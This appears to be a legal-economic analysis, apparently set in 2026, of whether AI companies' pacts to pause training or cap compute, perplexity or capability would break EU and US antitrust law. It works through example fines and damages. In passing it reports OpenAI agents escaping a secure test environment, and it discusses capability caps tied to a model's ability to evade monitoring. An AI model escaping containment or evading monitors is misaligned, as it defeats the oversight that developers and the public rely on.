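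The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, because Amodei had written that a waiver was needed and OpenAI went ahead without one. This is fairly weak evidence. A company may ask for a waiver because the law is unclear, and if courts treated the request as a sign of guilt, companies would stop asking. Carmakers in the recycling cartel behaved more suspiciously when they avoided formal approval of their document because it might create antitrust problems. Amodei and Lehane also disagreed about whether they needed a waiver, which would be odd if their companies had already agreed on a plan.

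### Why the plaintiffs don't call the danger fake

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they don't have to, because a sincere and worthy motive does not by itself make it lawful for rivals to agree to restrain competition. The Supreme Court applied this principle to colleges in *Alston*.

The concession both helps and hurts the claim that the companies agreed to slow down. Someone who truly fears a technology is more likely to mean a promise to slow down, but a company with that fear also has a reason to slow down alone. Under the *Twombly* standard, a complaint fails if the facts fit independent decisions just as well. The plaintiffs' best reply is Amodei's own call for cooperation, because there would have been little need to coordinate if every company had been willing to slow down regardless of its rivals.

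The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also sees AI as dangerous. He said it could "kill us all" if society left its safety to self-serving private agreements between powerful companies. His argument is about who should control the pace of development, which fits awkwardly with the claim for damages, because that claim treats slower progress itself as the subscribers' loss.

### What the companies allegedly limited

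The plaintiffs describe the alleged pact as a limit on the rate of improvement. They argue that rivals who agree that their progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harm consumers just as rivals who agree to make fewer goods do. The comparison matters because courts treat limits on output more harshly than almost any other agreement. Judge Breyer accepted a similar comparison between quality and output in the German carmakers' case, but then decided that a smaller AdBlue tank was not clearly a reduction in quality.

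The AI companies could make the same defence. If slower training gives their engineers time to stop an agent from attacking the wrong target, the product will arrive later but be safer, and a subscriber who lets the agent use an email account might prefer that. The defence is stronger if the companies would use the time to improve the model subscribers eventually get, for example through extra testing, than if the delay would only keep the companies level with each other.

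None of the public statements the plaintiffs rely on appears to contain a number. By contrast, the diesel carmakers agreed on a range of 10,000 kilometres between refills, the American carmakers on dates for installing devices, and the light-bulb makers on 1,000 hours. Ball took Amodei to want two more years to understand the models, but that wish has no starting date and no rule about what a company may build in the meantime.

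A pact this vague could still be illegal. The carmakers who signalled that they would not clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum had no exact level of cleaning in mind either. But the vagueness makes it harder to believe that the agreement exists. If OpenAI released a better model in November, neither Google nor a judge could tell whether it had broken the agreement, because there is no ceiling or schedule. Companies that could lose customers to a cheating rival usually want a way to detect cheating, which is why the light-bulb cartel paid for a laboratory to do so.

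The German car dealers had a few narrow examples but little sign of the broad "no arms race" pact they alleged. In the AI case, Amodei's call was openly about the pace of the whole industry, but the subscribers have no example of a model or training run that anyone held back because of it.

American antitrust law generally lets rivals lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to such lobbying. Before Amodei's essay, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the United States to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. A court would therefore have to separate what the executives asked the government to do from what they promised each other, which will be difficult because the same people used much the same language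 for both.

### Whether anything slowed

The companies had less than a week to slow anything before the plaintiffs sued. But an agreement can violate the Sherman Act before anyone carries it out, and a private plaintiff can seek a court order based on threatened harm. To recover damages, however, the plaintiffs must show that they have already lost something.

Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. The pause is poor evidence of an agreement, since the escape gave OpenAI an obvious reason of its own to stop.

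Anthropic's case is less clear. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, devotes a section to "voluntary actions" by Anthropic. A voluntary delay is lawful if Anthropic would have chosen it whatever its rivals did. But an executive whose company faces an antitrust suit has good reason to call its decisions voluntary, so the label alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be whether Anthropic told OpenAI or Google about the delay in advance and whether it expected them to delay training too.

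The plaintiffs could ask to add these events to their complaint. They would then need to separate delays caused by an agreement from delays that each company would have chosen anyway. The alleged agreement could still have slowed the companies even if they released new and better models, because the relevant comparison is with how fast they would have improved without it, not with their pace the year before.

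### How slower improvement could cost a subscriber money

A chatbot subscriber buys access to whatever model the company offers that month. Competition normally improves that model over time at roughly the same price. If rivals agree to slow development, the subscriber keeps paying the same amount for a worse model than competition would have provided.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service, and competition would raise its monthly value by $1 every month. If an agreement cuts that increase to 50 cents, the subscriber is 50 cents worse off in the first month, $1 worse off in the second, and so on.

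| Months since the slowdown began | Loss in that month | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $3 |
| 12 | $6 | $39 |
| 24 | $12 | $150 |

In general, if the agreement reduces each month's improvement by *d*, the total loss after *n* months is:

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

Doubling the length of a slowdown therefore nearly quadruples the total loss. In this example, the one-year loss is $39 million per million subscribers, or $117 million when trebled. After six days, the loss is close to zero. Suing this early therefore suits a request to stop the alleged agreement much better than a request for compensation.

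The example also assumes that subscribers would have kept the full benefit of better models. If the companies would have raised prices by half the value of each improvement, the subscribers' loss is half as large. If the companies would have offered their best models only on a more expensive plan, someone on the $20 plan might have lost very little.

Subscribers paid for a product, which gives them an advantage over the people who breathed smog, who could not claim treble damages. In 1979 the Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* that consumers who pay an inflated price for something for personal use have lost property, which is enough for such a claim. The plaintiffs can try to use that rule by arguing that a chatbot that improved more slowly should have been cheaper. People who use the free versions made no such payment, and the proposed class excludes them.

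The plaintiffs also have to estimate progress that never happened. Princo failed at a similar task because it could not show that Sony's unused disc technology would probably have worked. AI subscribers have better evidence, since the companies have released a long series of improving models and economists could extend the trend. But the trend would not show them what the next training run would have produced, or how much an ordinary subscriber would have valued it. A model that is better at advanced mathematics may be worth nothing extra to someone who uses it to write emails.

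If the plaintiffs could prove a real slowdown, harm to buyers would probably be easier to show than it was for AdBlue, where buyers seem to have gained while other people's health suffered. A pact to slow AI could instead make subscribers wait longer for a better product, and if Amodei's fears are justified, much of the benefit would go to people without a subscription. American courts might give that benefit little weight.

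Another group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft on a more conventional theory, alleging that it weakened OpenAI by forcing it to rely only on Microsoft's cloud computing. *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), which appears to be their complaint, alleges inflated prices, which are easier to measure than missing improvements. A federal judge in California still dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal is only weak evidence that the *Buist* plaintiffs will lose, because it concerned a company and its supplier, not an alleged pact between four rivals.

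### The companies' response and the remedy

None of the four companies immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment on 19 September, and press reports from that month record no formal answer in court. The nearest thing to a defence is OpenAI's statement before the suit that companies have often helped each other with safety and need no waiver to do so. That is a good answer to a complaint about sharing test results, but it would not justify an agreement on how fast to improve their AI, if the plaintiffs could prove one.

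Defendants in US lawsuits usually have 21 days to respond after being served with a complaint, or 60 if they waive formal service, and judges often grant more time. The first response in such cases is typically a motion to dismiss. The four companies could argue that their executives shared an opinion without making a commitment, and that subscribers have suffered no measurable loss. SpaceXAI could add that nobody has said it took part in the private talks.

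OpenAI might also try to stop subscribers from suing as a class. For years, its consumer terms have required individual arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $39, so this could end the case for many ChatGPT subscribers without any decision on the alleged agreement. The attempt might fail, since the judge in the Microsoft case refused to send those subscribers' claims to arbitration.

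The plaintiffs want a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction (a court order against the conduct). They could get the injunction without proving past losses if they proved an illegal agreement and a real threat of harm. But the order would not necessarily speed up development. The 1969 smog decree and its later version barred carmakers from agreeing on when to install pollution controls, but set no installation date for any of them. An order against the AI companies would probably work the same way. Anthropic could still delay its next model, and OpenAI could still read about the delay in the news and decide for itself whether to wait.

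## How a limit on training compute or model capability would be classified

No AI companies have publicly signed an agreement to cap their models, but in November and December 2026 senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic debated which measurement such a cap should use. The choice matters legally because a limit on computing power, a limit on capability and a pause restrain competition in different ways. No court has ruled on any of them, so older antitrust cases are the best guide.

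### The ceilings proposed in late 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to exceed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

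Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

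Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". This is a sensible reason to coordinate, but their statement would also help a plaintiff who had to prove what would have happened without an agreement, because it suggests that competition pushes companies to go further than they would like.

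Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which described Pachocki's plan as one that companies could adopt "individually", whereas Stanciuc described it as a request that rivals agree. The difference matters because a ceiling could count as an agreement in both Europe and the United States if each company accepts it because it expects the others to do the same, but not if each would keep it whatever its rivals did.

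The companies have also begun to publish the relevant data. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's scores give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's figures. The German carmakers also exchanged technical data, but they did so privately and included future tank sizes. Published past scores are much weaker evidence of collusion, though they would make a pact easier to police if the companies had one.

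Private discussions could matter more. Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

### What perplexity measures

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the only stage that perplexity measures, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results.

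To calculate perplexity, engineers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. Suppose those probabilities were 1/2 and 1/8 for two tokens. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

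OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers call pretraining loss:

loss = −(average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability given to each correct token

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early model, to under 0.8 for its newest models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is normal in research, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%. This numerically small change accompanied a move from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open problems in mathematics.

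The score has weaknesses as a shared limit. OpenAI measured it on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so other companies can't simply repeat the test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both predicted the whole word equally well. Scoring by character instead of by token would fix this second problem.

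Even on a shared test, the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. This is a problem for a limit that has to distinguish between two similar models, but it matters less for tracking progress over several years.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports three more practical objections from Kaplan. First, perplexity misses progress from reinforcement learning. Second, a company could change its training to make the score look worse without weakening the model, and avoid the limit at almost no cost. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic's overall capability scores for the following OpenAI models illustrate the first objection.

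| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A perplexity limit could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored higher on capability. The blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time, though not GPT-4.5.

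Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk that a model behaves in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models. They might then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

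These objections both help and hurt the companies' legal position. If companies can keep improving their products through reinforcement learning, a limit on pretraining harms buyers less, and an authority would have more trouble proving harmful effects. But the companies would also have more trouble showing that the limit made anyone safer. Under Europe's object rule, the remaining room for improvement might not help them much anyway. The Commission fined the carmakers even though they had fitted bigger tanks than they had agreed.

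Kaplan suggested also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. An agreed limit on the ability to evade monitoring should worry competition authorities least, since few customers want to pay for that ability, while overall capability is the main thing they pay for.

### The White House accord contains no ceiling

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord does not limit training compute, model capability or release dates.

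The accord instead calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the work. Companies should also ensure that their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. This restricts how a model behaves, not how capable it can be, so a company could comply with a much stronger model if it kept the model under control.

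The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. This promise matters more for competition law than the four layers do, because it gives rivals a regular occasion to discuss limits. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals. A shared testing method would resemble the carmakers' common AdBlue filler neck, which the Commission allowed. If the companies used the meetings to set a maximum score, they would be making a new agreement outside the accord.

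The accord also does not require anyone to stop. It describes voluntary steps and says that it may make sense to write them into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed it as self-policing of the kind that had failed with social media (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The subscribers suing in *Buist* make the opposite complaint, that the companies promised each other too much.

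### Limiting compute, capability or time

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used to train a model, and a capability cap is an agreed limit on how well a model may perform on a chosen measure. Pachocki's proposal is an unusual capability cap because it measures the model before training is finished. A pause stops certain work until a set date or until the companies meet a condition.

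| Type of agreement | What it limits | Closest earlier case | How a company could still improve its product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | An input | AdBlue tank size | Use the same compute more efficiently |
| Capability cap | Performance | The 1,000-hour light bulb | Improve qualities that the test does not measure |
| Pause | Timing | The carmakers' joint dates for smog controls | Do whatever work the pause does not cover |

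A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean more of its exhaust, and more computing power usually lets a company train a better model. In both cases, a firm can partly make up for a smaller input. BMW said a second device let its cars use less AdBlue, and AI companies keep finding more efficient ways to train. If efficiency doubles every year, a cap of 100 units would after one year allow a model that would have needed 200 units at the start, and after two years one that would have needed 400. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, gave a similar reason for preferring perplexity to compute, in comments quoted by thezvi.

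The comparison with AdBlue fails on benefits to buyers, who probably gained from small tanks. A smaller training run saves the company money, but a subscriber gains only if the company passes the saving on or if the resulting model is cheaper to use. A car's tank is also much easier to inspect than a rival's data centre. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company allocates its compute and letting outside evaluators monitor the figures. Such reports would help the public as well as the parties to a cap.

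A capability cap most resembles the light-bulb cartel's limit on bulb life. Both set a number that a laboratory can check, and both give companies an incentive to make products that perform worse on the test than they do for customers. But a shorter-lived bulb gave more light for the same electricity, whereas stopping a model from getting better at mathematics does not automatically make it safer or cheaper. The companies would have to show that they used the delay to achieve something.

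Another difference favours the AI companies. The bulb makers' limit had no condition for ending it, and a maker could not have gained an exemption by proving that a 2,000-hour lamp was safe. Altman and Brockman want each limit to end once companies have adequate safeguards. A cap with a clear, achievable condition looks more like a safety test than the bulb makers' limit does, but the resemblance to that limit grows if nobody specifies what would satisfy the condition or if the rivals themselves decide when it has been met.

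The American carmakers' agreement on dates for smog controls is the closest match to a training pause, because both make a company that is ready early wait. But the carmakers could still do research, and mainly delayed installing their devices. A training pause also stops the work that would show what the next model can do, so it leaves less evidence of what buyers lost. Delaying smog controls mostly harmed people who breathed the air, whereas delaying a dangerous AI model might protect outsiders and harm customers.

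### A four-company pact under European law

Suppose four AI companies sell 80% of subscriptions to advanced chatbots in Europe. They sign an agreement not to train any model with a loss below 0.75 on a shared test for six months. An outside auditor runs the test and can end the limit early by certifying a reliable way to monitor stronger models. The four can still set their own prices and improve existing models through reinforcement learning. A fifth developer, four months behind them, refuses to join.

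The companies have signed a pact, so the European Commission would not need to search for an agreement. It would probably start by treating the pact as a restriction by object, because the pact expressly limits technical development, which point (b) of Article 101(1) covers. Each company also has a fairly dependable way to exceed the limit, by training on more data with more computing power, just as the German carmakers could dependably exceed theirs by injecting more AdBlue.

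A good motive wouldn't prevent that classification. The Commission treated the washing-machine agreement as a restriction by object even though it approved of the aim and exempted the agreement. The four AI companies could argue that the context is different because they want to prevent a danger, while the carmakers agreed not to make their cars cleaner. They could also point out that no authority has dealt with a temporary limit that ends when a safety condition is met. But to cast doubt on the object classification, they would need to show significant benefits specific to the pact. Kaplan's warning that a pretraining limit may encourage riskier methods would make that harder.

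The Commission therefore has a good case, but a less certain one than its case against the carmakers. A court might hesitate to call the pact harmful by its nature when the alleged danger is competition to build more capable models. The Commission would then have to prove a restriction by effect.

For that, the Commission would compare what the companies released under the pact with what they would otherwise have released. Their 80% share would help the Commission, since most customers use a product that the pact restrains. The fifth developer would help the companies, especially if it would soon match their existing models and customers could easily switch to it. If the four used reinforcement learning to release much better models during the six months without crossing the 0.75 line, the Commission might struggle to show an appreciable loss.

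### The European exemption for joint research

The four-company pact would not qualify for the EU's block exemption for research and development, Regulation 2023/1066, which automatically allows many research agreements. The exemption's rationale is that joint research tends to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities, according to a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The pact involves no joint research, since each company only promises to limit its own work.

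Suppose they add a real joint project to develop better monitoring tools. Their market share would still be a problem. If the partners compete with each other, the exemption generally requires their combined share of the relevant market to be no more than 25%, and these four have 80% of chatbot subscriptions.

Companies below that threshold would still have to avoid the regulation's hardcore restrictions. If an agreement has one of these as its object, the whole agreement loses the exemption. They include fixing prices for outside customers and certain restrictions on where or to whom the partners may sell, but two others matter more for an AI pact.

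| Hardcore restriction | How it would apply to an AI pact |
|---|---|
| Stopping a partner from doing its own research in an unconnected field, or, once the joint project is over, in the same or a connected field | Partners could limit their own related research during the project, but would have to lift the limit when it ends |
| Limiting output or sales, with exceptions for matters such as joint production | A ban on releasing finished models would probably fall under this |

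Under the first item, companies that study monitoring together could perhaps limit the training of stronger models until the project ends, as Altman and Brockman would like. But the companies would have to persuade the Commission that monitoring a model and making it more capable are connected fields. The Commission might reply that a company can study monitoring while still making its models more capable, and that the research project is a pretext for the limit.

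An agreement that loses the block exemption can still be legal, but the companies must assess it under the ordinary rules, where they can argue about its object and effects. A hardcore restriction would make the agreement less likely to be found legal, because the Commission usually considers such restrictions harmful by object.

### Three American classifications

In the United States, an agreement to limit training compute or model capability could count as a limit on output, a limit on quality or a restraint on innovation. A plaintiff would prefer to call it a limit on output, because courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as per se illegal.

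Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal pause runs this risk because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits without examining them. He adds that a pause works only if the companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating, but that each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement and what it said.

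Felstead considers in most detail a design by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, but a serious risk if the companies sign a formal pausing agreement. He considers separate contracts between each company and the same auditor easier to defend than a formal agreement, but still legally risky, because one company's failed test still stops another company's product.

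His output argument is strongest for a pause that covers releases. It is weaker for the four-company ceiling, because the companies could still sign up as many subscribers as they liked and answer as many questions as their computers could handle. A plaintiff could say that they had cut the output of the forbidden model to zero, but that reasoning would make every agreement not to improve a product an output limit, since the improved version goes unsold. In the AdBlue case, Judge Breyer was open to comparing quality with output but still refused to condemn the agreement without a study of its effects.

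*Board of Regents* gives defendants only modest help. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, but the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college sport cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules. Anthropic, by contrast, can sell Claude without agreeing on anything with Google. A better argument for the AI companies is that judges have too little experience with safety limits to condemn them automatically.

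The second classification is a limit on quality, for which the relevant precedent is *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965). After a poor harvest of durum wheat, the best wheat for pasta, American manufacturers agreed on a recipe that was half durum and half other wheat. A federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's decision against them and treated the agreement as illegal per se.

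The court condemned the pact as price fixing by buyers. The manufacturers would otherwise have bid against each other for scarce durum wheat, and by agreeing on a recipe they cut their total demand and held down the wheat's price. The court did not hold that every agreement to lower quality is illegal per se, so the case is a weaker precedent against pacts to make a worse product than it first appears.

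This makes *National Macaroni* more relevant to a compute cap than to a perplexity limit. If chipmakers can supply 100 units of computing power and four AI companies want 130 between them, the companies will bid up the price. If they agree to use no more than 25 units each, their combined demand falls to the 100 units available, and they no longer have to outbid each other. A cap meant to slow AI could therefore also lower the price of computing power, its most expensive input.

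The comparison with the pasta makers might still fail. They wanted to hold down the price of durum, while the AI companies might care only about safety. A cap on training would also leave the companies free to use spare chips to serve customers, and if they did, their demand for chips might hardly fall. However, emails about saving money on chips would be very damaging, and companies that want to avoid the issue would do better to limit capability than compute.

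If a court rejected both routes to per se treatment, it would treat the pact as a restraint on innovation and apply the rule of reason. This seems the most likely result for the four-company ceiling, since it limits pretraining but not prices, sales or other improvements. The plaintiff would have to prove substantial harm to competition, which probably means showing that at least one company would have trained and released a better model without the pact. The best evidence would be internal plans for models the pact stopped.

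| Agreement | Likely American treatment | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause covering releases | Serious risk of per se illegality as an output limit | Whether a safety condition persuades a judge to examine the effects |
| Compute cap | Rule of reason, unless it looks like an attempt to hold down chip prices | Whether demand for chips would fall, and why the companies chose compute |
| Perplexity ceiling | Rule of reason | Whether buyers lose much if reinforcement learning continues |

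The four companies could change these results by adding terms. If they also agreed not to release models that beat their current products, reinforcement learning would no longer offer a way to compete, and the ceiling would look much more like a pause. If they made the ceiling part of a genuine joint research project, they could argue, as Philips and Sony did, that partners sometimes need to limit competition with their own venture, but they would have to explain why a project on monitoring needs a limit on training.

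### What a six-month freeze could take from users

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much improvement a freeze could prevent. Felstead notes METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. Suppose that when a freeze begins, the best models have a time horizon of 27 hours, meaning they can complete tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

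If a complete freeze held every company at 27 hours while competition would have continued the trend, the time horizon without the freeze after *t* months would be:

27 × 2^(*t*/4) hours

After six months, this gives about 76 hours. In eight-hour working days, users would have models that can do about three and a half days' work, rather than the more than nine days' work they would have had under competition.

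The result depends heavily on the trend. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead, it would reach about 86 hours.

Neither number measures damages, because a time horizon is not an amount of money. A software company that hands whole projects to an AI agent might pay a lot for the longer horizon, while many ordinary subscribers would pay nothing extra. A court would have to estimate what each group of customers would have paid and what the AI companies would have charged.

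The calculation also assumes that nobody outside the pact makes progress. Suppose the fifth developer is four months behind and improves at the same rate. Its models start at 13.5 hours and reach 27 hours after four months and about 38 after six. For customers who can switch, the gap would then be between 38 and 76 hours, not between 27 and 76. The outsider would reduce the harm to buyers but undermine the pact's safety purpose by selling a model beyond the point where the four had stopped.

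A perplexity ceiling would also allow some progress. The four companies could release models they had already trained and keep improving them through reinforcement learning, so the time horizon might rise well above 27 hours without anyone breaking the pact. A plaintiff would have to distinguish the progress that the ceiling prevented from the progress it redirected.

The loss would also depend on what happened after the limit ended. If the companies had used the six months to find better training methods, they might catch up with the old trend within weeks. If they resumed from 27 hours at the old rate, their models would stay six months behind where competition would have put them, and subscribers could keep losing out long afterwards.

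## What the theory changes in the legal exposure of a pause

Suppose four AI companies agree to stop training stronger models for six months but keep selling their existing models at the same prices. A lawyer could call this a cartel that cuts output or an agreement that limits innovation. Calling it a limit on innovation makes the companies easier to punish in Europe, where nobody has to show that prices rose. In the United States, the same description may help the companies, because a judge would probably want proof of harm before condemning the pause.

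### The same pause under two theories

| | Price or output cartel | Limit on innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Liability in the EU | Restriction by object if the pact fixes prices or limits sales | Probably a restriction by object, even if prices and sales stay the same |
| Liability in the US | Usually illegal per se | Probably the rule of reason |
| Proof of harm needed for liability | None in either system | None in the EU for a restriction by object, but substantial harm in the US |
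| Typical private claim | Buyers paid too much | Buyers got a worse product for the same money |
| EU fine | A percentage of sales | The same |
| US criminal charges | Possible | Unlikely |

The theory matters most in Europe when a pact does not restrict sales. Because Article 101(1)(b) lists technical development separately, the European Commission would not have to argue that a model nobody trained counts as lost output, and the companies could not defend the pact by showing that their prices had not changed.

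American plaintiffs prefer to argue about output, as the subscribers in *Buist* do. Michael Carrier, a law professor, studied American rule-of-reason decisions from 1999 to 2009 and found that about 97% of the cases ended because the plaintiff could not show harm to competition. A plaintiff who accepts that the case is about harm to innovation therefore takes on a burden that very few plaintiffs have met.

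A defendant would want an American judge to see the pause as a limit on research. But a company that also sells in Europe would have to be careful about arguing this, because it would be admitting much of what the European Commission needs to prove, and the Commission can read American court filings.

Buyers can sue under both theories, although federal law generally gives damages only to those who bought directly from a member of the pact. A business that uses Claude through another company's software would usually have to rely on state law. State attorneys general can sue too, and as Felstead points out, a federal decision not to enforce the law doesn't bind them.

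The choice of theory could matter more to chipmakers. If the AI companies capped training compute to push down the price of chips, a chipmaker would be the cartel's target and could claim its losses. If they agreed to limit innovation and bought fewer chips as a result, a court might well treat the lost sales as a side effect. A rival AI company that stayed outside the pact and kept training would probably have gained from the pause and so have no losses to claim.

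European law lets anyone who lost money because of an infringement seek compensation, but claimants recover only their actual loss plus interest. A Commission decision would prove the infringement for them, but not the size of their loss.

Criminal risk in the United States depends heavily on whether a pause is classified as a per se offence, such as price fixing, because the Justice Department generally reserves criminal charges for those offences. The best guide to how prosecutors might treat a limit on technology is the smog case, in which the department filed a civil suit although its own lawyers had recommended criminal charges. A pause that executives announced publicly would be an even less attractive criminal case, since juries tend to associate crime with secrecy. EU competition law has no prison sentences, and the Commission fines only companies and their associations.

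### What the Commission might fine

Under both theories, the Commission would calculate the fine as it did in the AdBlue case, including the entry fee:

fine = sales × (annual percentage × years + entry percentage)

Both percentages were 16% in that case, which is typical for a price cartel. So the Commission treated a limit on technical development as seriously as a price cartel, apart from the 20% discount for novelty.

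Suppose one of the four AI companies has relevant European sales of €2 billion a year, and the Commission uses the same percentages with no discount. Sixteen percent of those sales is €320 million. For a six-month pause, the company would pay half of that (€160 million) for duration and the full amount as an entry fee, for a total fine of €480 million.

| Length of the pause | Amount for duration | Entry fee | Fine |
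|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €27 million | €320 million | €347 million |
| 6 months | €160 million | €320 million | €480 million |
| 2 years | €640 million | €320 million | €960 million |

Pausing for one month instead of six would reduce a company's fine by only €133 million, because most of the fine is for joining, however long the pause lasts. The six-month fine is nearly half of what the company would sell in Europe during the pause. Settling would reduce it by 10%, to €432 million, and the first company to report the others could pay nothing.

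The €2 billion is the least certain number because the pause limits future models, which have no sales. The Commission would probably use sales of the existing models instead, much as it used sales of diesel cars that already had AdBlue systems. The companies could reply that most customers were buying something the pause did not affect, such as a cheap model for summarising documents.

The Commission can also raise a fine for a company with a very large business outside the affected market, which could matter for Google, or lower one if public authorities encouraged the conduct. No fine may exceed 10% of a company's total worldwide turnover in the previous year. The Commission might instead impose a symbolic fine for a sincere safety agreement, or close the case without a fine in return for binding promises to end the pause.

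### Why missing improvements are hard to price

In an ordinary price-fixing case, buyers have receipts showing what they paid. If four companies raised the price of a monthly subscription from $20 to $22 for six months, an economist would need to work out whether the price would have stayed at $20 without the cartel. If so, each subscriber lost $12.

A subscriber who sues over a pause would have paid the same $20 a month without it. As in *Buist*, the plaintiff would therefore have to estimate the value of models that nobody trained. That estimate also depends on how quickly the companies catch up after the pause.

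In the earlier example, competition would have raised the monthly value of a $20 service by $1 every month. If the pause stops all improvement for six months, each subscriber loses a total of $21 by the end of the pause. The table tracks the loss across 10 million subscribers for another year, under three assumptions about how quickly the companies catch up.

| After the pause | Loss per subscriber | Total loss | After trebling |
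|---|---|---|---|
| The companies catch up at once | $21 | $210 million | $630 million |
| They catch up steadily over six months | $36 | $360 million | $1.08 billion |
| They stay six months behind for the year | $93 | $930 million | $2.79 billion |

The plaintiffs' claim is more than four times as large in the last row as in the first, although the pause is the same in both. Evidence about which row is right would consist mostly of the companies' internal plans.

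American courts give plaintiffs some help in proving damages. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court let a jury make a reasonable estimate where the defendants' conduct had made exact proof impossible. It reasoned that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of the uncertainty it created. But plaintiffs must first show that they suffered some loss, and the jury may not guess at the amount.

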